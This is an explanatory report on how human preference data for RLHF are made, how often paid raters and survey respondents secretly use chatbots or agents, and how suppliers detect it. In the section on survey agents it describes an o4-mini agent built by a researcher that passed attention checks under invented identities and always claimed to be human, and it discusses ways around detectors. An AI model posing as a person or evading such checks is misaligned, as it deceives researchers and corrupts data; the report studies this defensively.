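# Paid Human Raters Who Use AI, and What It Does to Preference Data

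## How human preference data are made and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of model answers. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and record which is best, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Most of these people are paid. A data worker is anyone paid to write, rate or check material that others use to train or test AI systems. A rater is a data worker who judges model answers, and a requester is the company or researcher who commissions the work. Some data workers give the task to a language model and submit its output as their own judgement or writing, a practice called undisclosed substitution.

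*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of a language model into three parts: instruction tuning on example answers; preference tuning, where RLHF is the dominant method; and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Human preference matters most where a program cannot check the result, as when judging whether a short story is engaging.

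### One comparison, from prompt to dataset

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), for example, collected 40,476 comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. They took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and generated two answers to each prompt, using two different models from a pool of 17.

A rater reads the prompt and both answers and picks a whole-number score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). There is no zero, though a rater can mark that neither answer is valid. The rater also writes a reason in one or two sentences (10 to 50 words). Three to five raters do this independently for each pair. The instructions encourage them to search the internet, for instance to check a factual claim, but prohibit language-model tools.

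The NVIDIA team then filtered the scores, dropping any pair that a rater had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. If five raters give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the filter keeps −2, −2 and −1, whose average rounds to −2, and the dataset records that the first answer is better. This works well against a lone careless rater but badly against raters who share a source. If two people give −2 and −1 while three others paste in the same chatbot's verdict of 2, the filter keeps the three copies and discards the two human judgements.

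A reviewer, who is also a data worker, often checks raters' work before it enters the dataset. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the supplier Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation, in addition to automated checks. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects also look for signs that a rater used AI, according to internal documents that the news site 404 Media obtained (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

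Honest raters often disagree, which limits what a reviewer can infer from an odd choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure on a different measure, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute it partly to the filter, which had removed the outlying scores and the most disputed pairs.

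### From labels to a trained model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers raters are more likely to prefer. NVIDIA built its reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model, by adding a layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a score.

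The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them, and P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−d), turns any number d into a value between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A scores 0.405 more than B, e^−0.405 is about 0.667, so P is 1/1.667, or 60%. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

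Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the labels. Each label carries a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled choice, and training lowers the average penalty over the whole dataset. If the model predicts a 60% chance that A is preferred, the penalty is 0.51 when the label favours A and 0.92 when it favours B. If 60 of 100 labels on a pair favour A, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the logarithm of 60/40, or 0.405. If 80 labels favour A, it rises to 1.386. The formula has no term for who or what produced the labels, so twenty extra labels from a chatbot move the score as far as twenty from people.

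The last stage trains the policy, the language model that the developer wants to improve. NVIDIA used the algorithm REINFORCE Leave One Out. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes each answer more likely if it scored above the average of the others and less likely if it scored below. Developers usually restrain the policy during this stage because it can drift towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the policy moved away from its starting point.

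At this stage the reward model scores answers in place of people. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model's dataset held about 33,000 prompts. The final stage used roughly 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model applied whatever it had learned from its labels, right or wrong, to answers that no rater had seen.

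The choice of labels can greatly affect the policy. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English-language subsets of their data and another on the multilingual subset, then used each to train the same starting policy. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, the policy's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. The training prompts also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

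### Who employs the raters

The company that trains the model rarely hires the raters itself, instead paying a supplier that engages contractors. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied and managed the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another firm, Translated, did the same for multilingual prompts. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts and work experience as a software engineer for coding prompts. By comparison, OpenAI used about 40 contractors in 2022, whom it found through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork.

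Some AI companies get their raters through intermediaries. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which relays the same investigation, says each contractor summarises what the user wanted, then critiques several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. A Russian-language account of the investigation, The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, says the supplier Mercor organises the work and a firm called Crossing Hurdles recruits the people. Google has a similar arrangement. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's interviews with raters who worked on Google's Gemini models, one of whom had joined through the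 supplier GlobalLogic.

Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to one of the documents Cox obtained, some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors.

Intermediaries between raters and the companies that use their data keep information from both. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes a Mercor contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, who wrote sample prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Other workers then reviewed them. Her managers referred to the company receiving the data only as "the client".

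The requester also has a limited view of how ratings are made. Wang and colleagues had every score and noticed that raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm scores, near −2 and 2, while scores from Translated clustered around zero. They could only guess at the cause, suggesting that the two firms might train their raters differently or that the multilingual prompts might be easier.

On open crowd platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, requesters post small tasks, which often take a few minutes each, and registered workers pick them up. Prolific is similar, but mainly serves researchers who need study participants. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes RLHF raters as typically crowdsourced workers. That description fits the raters behind some early preference datasets better than the screened specialists whom NVIDIA and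 Mercor's clients now pay for. A rate of AI use measured on an open platform may not hold inside a supplier's project, because recruitment, pay and supervision differ.

### Four ways to use a model on the task

A worker can paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and submit its choice. The preference label then records the chatbot's choice. If the worker adds a reason by hand, they are justifying a judgement they did not make.

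A rater may read both answers and choose one, then have a chatbot write the reason for the choice. The label is still human, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from the choice, so the reward may not be harmed at all. But the reviewer loses the main evidence that the rater read the answers and thought about them.

It is harder to classify raters who choose an answer first and then ask a chatbot for a second opinion. If the chatbot agrees, the label stays the same. If it disagrees, the rater may keep or change the answer, and the dataset does not show which. The chatbot therefore influences only the labels for pairs on which it and the rater disagree, and those are the pairs where a human label is most useful.

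A worker uses AI most fully by having an agent do the whole task. An agent is a language model connected to software, such as a web browser, that it can operate by itself. It opens the task, reads the answers, selects a score, types a reason and submits the form, so the worker need not see the prompt. The score, the reason and the behaviour on the page, such as the time between opening and submitting the task, all come from the agent.

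A single worker may do all of these in one afternoon. Reviewers can do them too, since they also read text and comment on it.

### Permitted help and undisclosed substitution

Whether a rater's use of AI counts as undisclosed substitution depends on what the requester allows and what the rater discloses. Two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, openly used labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. Training on labels that a model openly produces is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A rater on HelpSteer3-Preference who secretly used GPT-4 to judge responses would have produced the same kind of label but broken the project's rules.

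Requesters differ on which tools they let raters use. NVIDIA allowed web search but banned language-model tools, though the two are harder to separate now that search engines often put a model-written summary above their links. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" the use of language models to complete projects. The instructions for reviewers on OpenAI's projects go further and ban AI translation and the writing-correction program Grammarly. A reviewer who judges the work unaided and then uses Grammarly to correct a comment has broken that rule, but the judgement is still the reviewer's own. Breaking the rules therefore overlaps with letting AI make the judgement but is not the same thing, so a count of one is a poor measure of the other.

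Disclosure also changes what the requester can do with the data. A developer who orders labels from GPT-4 can look up its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite its accuracy of 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of how well a model picks the better answer, and its known tendency to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. They also note that OpenAI's terms restrict some commercial uses of such labels. In their own dataset, they replaced the ChatGPT replies in the earlier turns of each conversation so that no ChatGPT text would remain, even as context. A rater who pasted in a reason from ChatGPT would reintroduce such text without NVIDIA's knowledge.

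Mathematical models of preference data mostly leave out the possibility that a rater copied the label from a chatbot. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each record as a prompt, two answers and a label, and points out that standard methods assume, often implicitly, that a person produced the label and that it is a random draw from the population's preferences. The paper's own model adds a careless rater, who flips a coin. If the population prefers A 60% of the time and a rater is careless on half the pairs, the rater will choose A 55% of the time, so carelessness pulls the scores of A and B closer together. Copied labels can be consistent and well argued, and they instead pull the scores towards the chatbot's preferences, which may favour A more or less than people do.

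Liu and colleagues stress that the company cannot directly observe the quality of a rater's work, while the rater has to make the effort. If raters can substitute AI output for their own judgement, the company also cannot observe whether a judgement came from the rater at all. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, and not to human values at large. A company that pays for human judgement today may be fitting its model partly to the output of another model, without knowing which one, how the rater prompted it, or how many of the labels it supplied.

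## How often paid online workers use language models

Since 2023, published estimates of the share of paid online workers who use language models have ranged from under 1% to more than 80%. Almost all come from writing tasks and surveys on open crowd platforms. Some studies count people who used a chatbot for at least one answer, while others count agents that complete a whole survey alone, so very different figures can both be right.

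### Medical summaries on Mechanical Turk, 2023

An early estimate came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical research paper in about 100 words. They received 48 summaries of 16 abstracts from 44 workers, and kept 46 after removing duplicates. They chose the task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so it probably attracted more AI use than most crowd work at the time.

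A script on the page recorded keystrokes, including copying and pasting. The team also trained a classifier to tell human-written text from model-written text. The human examples were the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for a 2019 paper, before ChatGPT existed. For the model examples, the team gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and generated 320 summaries. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen in training, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

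The classifier gives each summary a probability of being model-written, so the estimated share of model-written summaries depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries counted as model-written, or 46% (95% confidence interval 31% to 61%). With a cut-off of 98%, 15 did, or 33% (20% to 45%). These two cut-offs give the published range of 33–46%. The confidence intervals account for the small sample but not for classifier errors.

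The keystrokes gave a partial check on the classifier. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, though often only phrases from the abstract. Thirteen of the pasted summaries shared little text with the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of these as model-written, even at the stricter cut-off. Workers typed the other five summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. But with so few summaries, a classifier that wrongly flagged a quarter of human ones would still get all five right about 24% of the time.

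The estimate is more than three years old and covers one task. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), a later experiment on discouraging AI use, found a similar level of use, around 30% according to Prolific.

### Help with survey answers, 2024 and 2025

Later studies mostly used surveys with some open-ended questions. In 2024 Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked people on Prolific whether they used AI to answer such questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds said they never had, about a quarter said they sometimes used it for help with writing, and less than 10% said they used it very frequently. These figures count everyone who had ever used AI this way, so the share of AI-assisted answers in any one survey could be much lower. However, some people may have hidden their use.

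Researchers can record what participants do on the page instead of relying on them to report AI use honestly. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. A chatbot had obviously written some of the answers, such as abstract summaries of all the earlier instructions. But people also copy text to look up a word or save their own draft, so 45% is better read as a rough upper limit on the share who used a chatbot.

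In the main study, the team blocked copying and pasting and added several checks for automated responses. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste. Because several things had changed at once, it is unclear how much AI use the team had prevented and how much had continued by other means. The other checks caught few people, with little overlap between them. For example, a hidden instruction to include the word "hazelnut" caught 16 participants, but only two of them scored low on a separate test for bots. Several participants who had passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

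Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared two platforms by running the same five-minute survey on drones and privacy with 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. All participants were in the United States and had an approval rate above 98%, meaning requesters had accepted almost all their previous work. The researchers used a stricter rule, flagging anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI.

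This rule flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the Prolific figure is based on only four flagged people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The rule flagged one of 50 people in a ten-minute version of the survey on Prolific, and nobody in a version that asked people not to use AI. Neither result differed significantly from the original 8%.

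Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a model. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% of participants admitted using one, but someone clicking at random would sometimes have chosen that answer too. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none of those on Prolific did, so some of the Mechanical Turk accounts may have belonged to a coordinated group. If so, the 83.7% figure is a poor guide to what independent workers do.

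The largest of these keystroke studies is *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which covers 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answer required. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with their final answer to see whether they could have typed it. About 9% could not have typed their answers, even though the studies included measures to deter cheating.

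This method gives strong evidence that text came from outside the answer box, but it cannot show whether AI wrote it. Another person might have written the text, or the participant might have prepared it in another program. The method also misses people who read a chatbot's answer on one screen and retype it on another. The true rate of AI use could therefore be higher or lower than 9%.

The people in this 9% scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than other participants, so screening only for poor answers would not have removed them. But their answers to questionnaire scales were less consistent, and they were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. The researchers' simulations indicate that this much undetected cheating can shrink an observed effect by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. The smaller effect accounts for most of that increase.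 The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a 10% smaller effect needs about 23% more people.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Every detector misses some AI users and wrongly flags some other people. The true-positive rate is the share of AI users it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else it flags. The flagged group contains both kinds of people:

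flagged share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the usual correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If it flags 38% of workers, the estimated true share is (38 − 5)/(95 − 5), or about 37%, so the correction changes little. If it flags 6%, the estimate is (6 − 5)/90, or about 1%. Among 1,000 workers, about 50 of the 60 flagged would not have used AI.

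Low estimates are sensitive to small errors because they depend on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the false-positive rate is really 3%, the 6% result implies that about 3.3% of workers use AI, three times the earlier estimate. If the rate is 6%, the estimate drops to zero. The same increase from 3% to 6% lowers the higher estimate only from 38% to 36%.

Missed AI users, by contrast, make the estimates too low. If the detector catches only half of AI users instead of 95%, the original estimates rise from 37% to 73% and from 1% to 2%. This is a serious problem in practice because researchers usually measure the true-positive rate on model answers they generated themselves, while workers may use other models, write different prompts or edit the output.

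Modest assumptions about detection errors give a wide range for the true share of AI users in the keystroke study, which flagged 9% of participants. If the method caught every AI user but also wrongly flagged 3% of honest participants, the true share would be about 6%. If it flagged no honest participants but missed half of the AI users, the true share would be 18%.

### Agents that complete surveys alone

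In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested what an autonomous agent can do by building one with OpenAI's o4-mini and having it fill in surveys under invented identities. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which test whether a respondent is reading carefully. When asked whether it was a person or a language model, it answered as a person every time.

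Passing an attention check is no longer good evidence that a person answered a survey. But Westwood ran the agent himself and did not measure how many workers use one. He writes that AI fraud is probably occurring but that no precise measure of its scale exists. The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), and he received the journal's Cozzarelli Prize for it in April, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

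In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three ready-made AI agents on a survey. Google's Gemini agent refused to complete it in all 90 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude agent completed it 35 times and Perplexity's 28 times. Claude and Perplexity almost always identified themselves as AI when asked. A worker who wanted to hide their use of an agent would have to get around this behaviour, though Westwood's results suggest that this was already possible.

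The largest attempt to count AI agents in real survey samples is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, posted in April 2026 by a team led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific. The team studied 5,200 respondents recruited in 13 groups from ten platforms. To detect agents, they used six behavioural signs and an automated check of the environment in which each respondent completed the survey. On Mechanical Turk, 11% to 16% of respondents looked automated, compared with 1% or less on every other platform.

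Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gives the underlying numbers as fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from the other sources and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. It also describes how Prolific, which funded the study, validated its checker. Five agents each completed a survey 25 times, and the checker identified all 125 responses while wrongly flagging none of 124 human ones. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) had already reported 100% accuracy in the company's internal testing.

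The checker flagged none of the 124 people in the test, which suggests that false positives are rare but not that they never happen. A checker that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people would still flag none of 124 about one time in twenty. All the flags outside Mechanical Turk could therefore be mistakes, which would strengthen the study's claim that agents are rare there. That claim would be in more doubt if the checker often missed agents unlike the five in the test. If it caught only one in ten such agents, a flagged share of 1% could mean that 10% of responses came from them.

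Gordon thinks the responses flagged on Mechanical Turk came mostly from older scripted bots, programs that fill in forms without understanding the questions. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three AI chatbots his team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. This is good evidence for his view, although a weak or badly instructed AI agent could also give poor answers. It does not rule out capable agents that the checker missed.

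Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to work on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the result and said that nobody outside the company could verify the result because Prolific had not shared the checker. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data at the University of California, Davis, and did not take part, called the analysis "rigorous". Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, wrote that the low figures did not reassure him, because the capability is real and will keep improving.

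Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They developed questions that separated verified people from three AI agents, then put those questions to respondents on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives rates of 6% for Prolific, 10% for the recruitment company CloudResearch and 40% for Mechanical Turk.

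Even if these tests detected every agent, the correction formula would lower the three figures to about 3.7%, 7.8% and 38.5%. The Prolific estimate is the least certain. Online respondents may be less attentive than people tested in person, and if 5% of them failed by mistake, Prolific's corrected figure would fall to about 1%, close to Gordon's estimate. The figure for Mechanical Turk would still be about 37%.

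CloudResearch says it detects agents on its own platform at a rate below 0.1%, about a hundredth of the failure rate Zhang and colleagues found there. People who paste a test question into a chatbot may explain part of the gap. They could fail a test designed to detect agents, while a system that looks for automated behaviour would correctly identify them as human. CloudResearch, like Prolific, also has a commercial interest in a low count.

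### The dispute over Westwood's experiment

Prolific responded to Westwood in Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, saying that his agent had passed the easy tests but not the ones that matter. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, told the Association for Psychological Science that sending an agent to one's own survey is much easier than getting it into a survey on a monitored platform.

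Rothschild, Barari and colleagues give the fullest version of this criticism in *Reply to Westwood* (2026). They distinguish a person who uses a model to help with answers, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates on a platform without human involvement. They accept that Westwood demonstrated the second but say he did not test the third, which is much harder because an agent on a platform such as Prolific would need to build a credible account history and get past checks on devices and behaviour across many surveys.

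Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from reproducing the result. In a 2026 PNAS letter, Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued that AI contamination of surveys "is real and substantial" and reported how many responses they had flagged. Rothschild and colleagues object that the letter omits the survey questions and the sampling and analysis methods. They expect its rate of AI assistance to be too high, because they see no sign that Westwood and Frederick applied established methods for reducing AI use before measuring it.

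The reply also involves competing interests. Gordon is one of its five authors, and David Rothschild previously advised Prolific. They submitted it to PNAS in February 2026 and published it themselves, unchanged, after the journal rejected it in May. None of this makes the distinction between capability and use less valid. But outsiders can't test either side's claims, because Westwood has withheld his agent's code and Prolific has withheld its checker.

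For data work, it may not matter much whether an agent can stay on a platform without human help, which is the harder task. A worker with a real account has already passed the identity checks and built up a history, so letting an agent do a task requires only the second kind of use in Rothschild and colleagues' list, which Westwood showed can work. It is still uncertain how well a platform's checks would catch a sudden change in the account's behaviour.

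### Why the figures differ

| Study | Platform and date | Task and sample | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | 46 medical summaries | Trained classifier | 33–46% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | 928 people in three studies | Keystrokes compared with answers | about 9% |
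| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Privacy survey, 50 people | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Same survey, 49 people | Same | 83.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven platforms, published 2026 | Survey respondents | Failed AI tests, uncorrected | 6–41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, posted April 2026 | Survey, about 400 people | Automated check and behavioural signs | 11–16% |
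| Gordon and colleagues | Other platforms, posted April 2026 | Survey, about 4,800 people | Same | 1% or less |

The platform has the clearest effect on how often workers use AI. Xu and Malkin found a tenfold difference between the two sites, despite using the same survey, pay and approval threshold on both. The threshold did little to screen out AI use on Mechanical Turk, where every participant had an approval rate above 98%. One possible reason is that requesters approve AI-written work without recognising it, so workers can use AI often and still keep a good record.

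Mechanical Turk also had problems before chatbots existed, and researchers have sometimes blamed software for what people did. In a 2022 paper, Margaret Webb and June Tangney concluded that less than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. In a series of studies between 2018 and 2023, Litman's team showed the holders of accounts with a history of poor data pictures of objects whose names differ between American and Indian English, such as eggplant, which is called brinjal in Indian English. The account holders gave the Indian name in 96% of cases, and video interviews confirmed that people were behind the accounts. A high rate of suspicious answers on this platform may therefore reflect organised human fraud as well as AI use.

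AI use depends on the task, because chatbots save the most effort when people have to write. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third. Estimates depend at least as much on what a study counts. Gordon and colleagues found few agents outside Mechanical Turk, but they also found people using models to improve their answers, especially on open-ended or difficult questions. They say this evidence is consistent with other recent work. Their figure of 1% or less for agents therefore does not measure the share of workers who use AI.

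It is hard to tell how use has changed over time. Estimates for Mechanical Turk rose from 33–46% in 2023 to 83.7% in 2025, but the two studies were small and used different tasks, workers and detection methods.

### What is missing for preference labels

None of these studies measured AI use among people who compare two model answers and choose the better one. Xu and Malkin's review of earlier estimates covers summaries, surveys and a focus group, and it mentions no measurement of pairwise preference labelling either. Testimony and leaked documents exist for AI training projects, but they do not give a rate.

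Raters who compare answers could use chatbots more or less often than people taking surveys. Choosing an answer takes only a click, so a chatbot saves no typing, but a rater may have to read two long answers and check their claims, which a chatbot can speed up. Many projects also ask for a written reason, and the survey evidence applies more directly to that part of the work. Neither the 8% on Prolific nor the 83.7% on Mechanical Turk is a good default estimate for a supplier's project.

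Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question about a short explanation. Three current chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin suggest that some participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly themselves. A rater who did this would submit a polished reason from a model alongside a nearly random preference label.

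## Why people paid to train AI use AI, and what is known from inside the industry

People who work on AI training projects have told journalists that colleagues use AI to do the work, and that some lose their jobs for it. The most detailed account is Cox's September 2026 article for 404 Media, which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. All three spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to talk to the press.

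### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. In a group of 5,000, "tons" could mean 50 people or 500, and it doesn't include anyone who wasn't caught.

One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

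Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A company spokesperson said Mercor invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. This supports the contractors' account of dismissals, but the spokesperson did not say how many people had been removed.

Reviewers may not use AI-detection tools such as GPTZero because, according to one internal document, they are unreliable. Instead, reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious, since raters could then hide it. As a result, honest raters who work fast or repeat themselves cannot answer a suspicion, because they don't know what it is based on.

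Contractors also post examples in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and ask "Is this AI?" One contractor said the answer is usually yes. But colleagues who answer are guessing from the same signs, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Most of the signs depend on written text, so if a rater copies only a chatbot's choice between two answers, a reviewer has little to go on except how fast the rater worked.

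Contractors on Project Lily rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make it less flattering and stop it from presenting itself as human, as Cox had reported a week earlier. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that the raters flag obvious factual errors but do not otherwise grade accuracy. A reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

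Project Lily therefore relies on people's sense of tone. A rater who asked ChatGPT which reply was less flattering would be using the model to judge the fault the project is meant to correct. But the contractors who described AI use to Cox worked on various OpenAI projects, so their accounts may not apply to Project Lily.

A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst answer. They doubted it made much difference, since hundreds of other people also rate the answers, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. A filter like NVIDIA's, which drops outlying scores, would often remove one saboteur's ratings. Still, a supplier that stopped all AI use would not necessarily get careful judgements, because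 raters who do not want to read the answers can choose one without reading them.

### What AI trainers told New Scientist

In June 2026, New Scientist reported on people who use chatbots to do their work training AI models. HuffPost Greece relays the interviews with three of them, under the names Alice, Bob and Carol.

Alice uses ChatGPT for training tasks and doesn't feel guilty. She said that every company she had worked for had clear rules on AI use and was visibly trying to catch people, but she did not think they could stop it. Workers can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, so she thinks only the most careless get caught. If she is right, the workers whom suppliers dismiss are not representative of everyone who uses AI, because more careful users go undetected.

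Bob used AI against the rules, and his employer then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. A forum thread started by Infrapink quotes passages from the article that identify the platform as Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, and the monitoring software as Hubstaff. Hubstaff took screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals, and Bob checked them for ChatGPT in another tab or a minimised window. Sometimes the name of a desktop folder revealed a worker's AI use. The screenshots would miss a chatbot on a phone. Bob also said that managers "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning", so a formal ban can coexist with lax enforcement by supervisors.

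Carol, who was terrified of losing her income, began by using AI to check her work against the project's guidelines. After that, it became easier to run everything through a model. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, so she uses one model to help write the scenario and another to help create the accompanying files. She feels somewhat guilty.

Her account shows how someone can go from using AI for help that seems allowed to letting it do the work, without clearly deciding to cheat. It is also about writing rather than choosing between two answers. Using AI to help write a test scenario affects which situations the trained model encounters, while using it to supply a preference label affects which answer counts as better.

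Workers may also learn these methods from one another. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes private WhatsApp groups where data workers share tricks such as using AI models for their tasks, disguising their location and keeping several accounts in case a platform suspends one.

### How far the testimony goes

These accounts are good evidence that data workers substitute AI output for their own work and that suppliers police it. Several people admitted to something they could lose their jobs for, and leaked instructions and Mercor's statement support the claim that companies look for such substitution.

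These accounts do not show what share of contractors used AI. Cox's articles invite contractors to contact him, and people with a grievance or a striking story may be more likely to respond. Three or four such sources cannot represent a project of more than ten thousand people. Even if Mercor published the number of dismissals, it would depend on both how many people used AI and how hard the company looked for it.

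Contractors' testimony also cannot establish how using AI in place of human judgment affected a released model, because contractors rarely know which of their ratings passed review, which model those ratings trained or how much they counted. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that models trained on AI-generated content can "collapse", losing much of their ability, but he called this a worst case that probably does not happen in practice because some human data remain. Lee was giving his expectation about training data in general, not a measurement of OpenAI's models.

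### Pay, time limits and sudden endings

Alice blamed her employers. Planet Earth and Beyond's *"AI Inbreeding" Is Making An Already Bad Problem Even Worse* quotes her as saying, "If these companies want quality data, then they should offer quality contracts." She described very low pay, as few hours as possible, and projects that end without warning.

Other sources support much of this description. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Eight unpaid hours of waiting a week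 would lower the real rate to about $11.75 an hour for someone on the median wage and hours.

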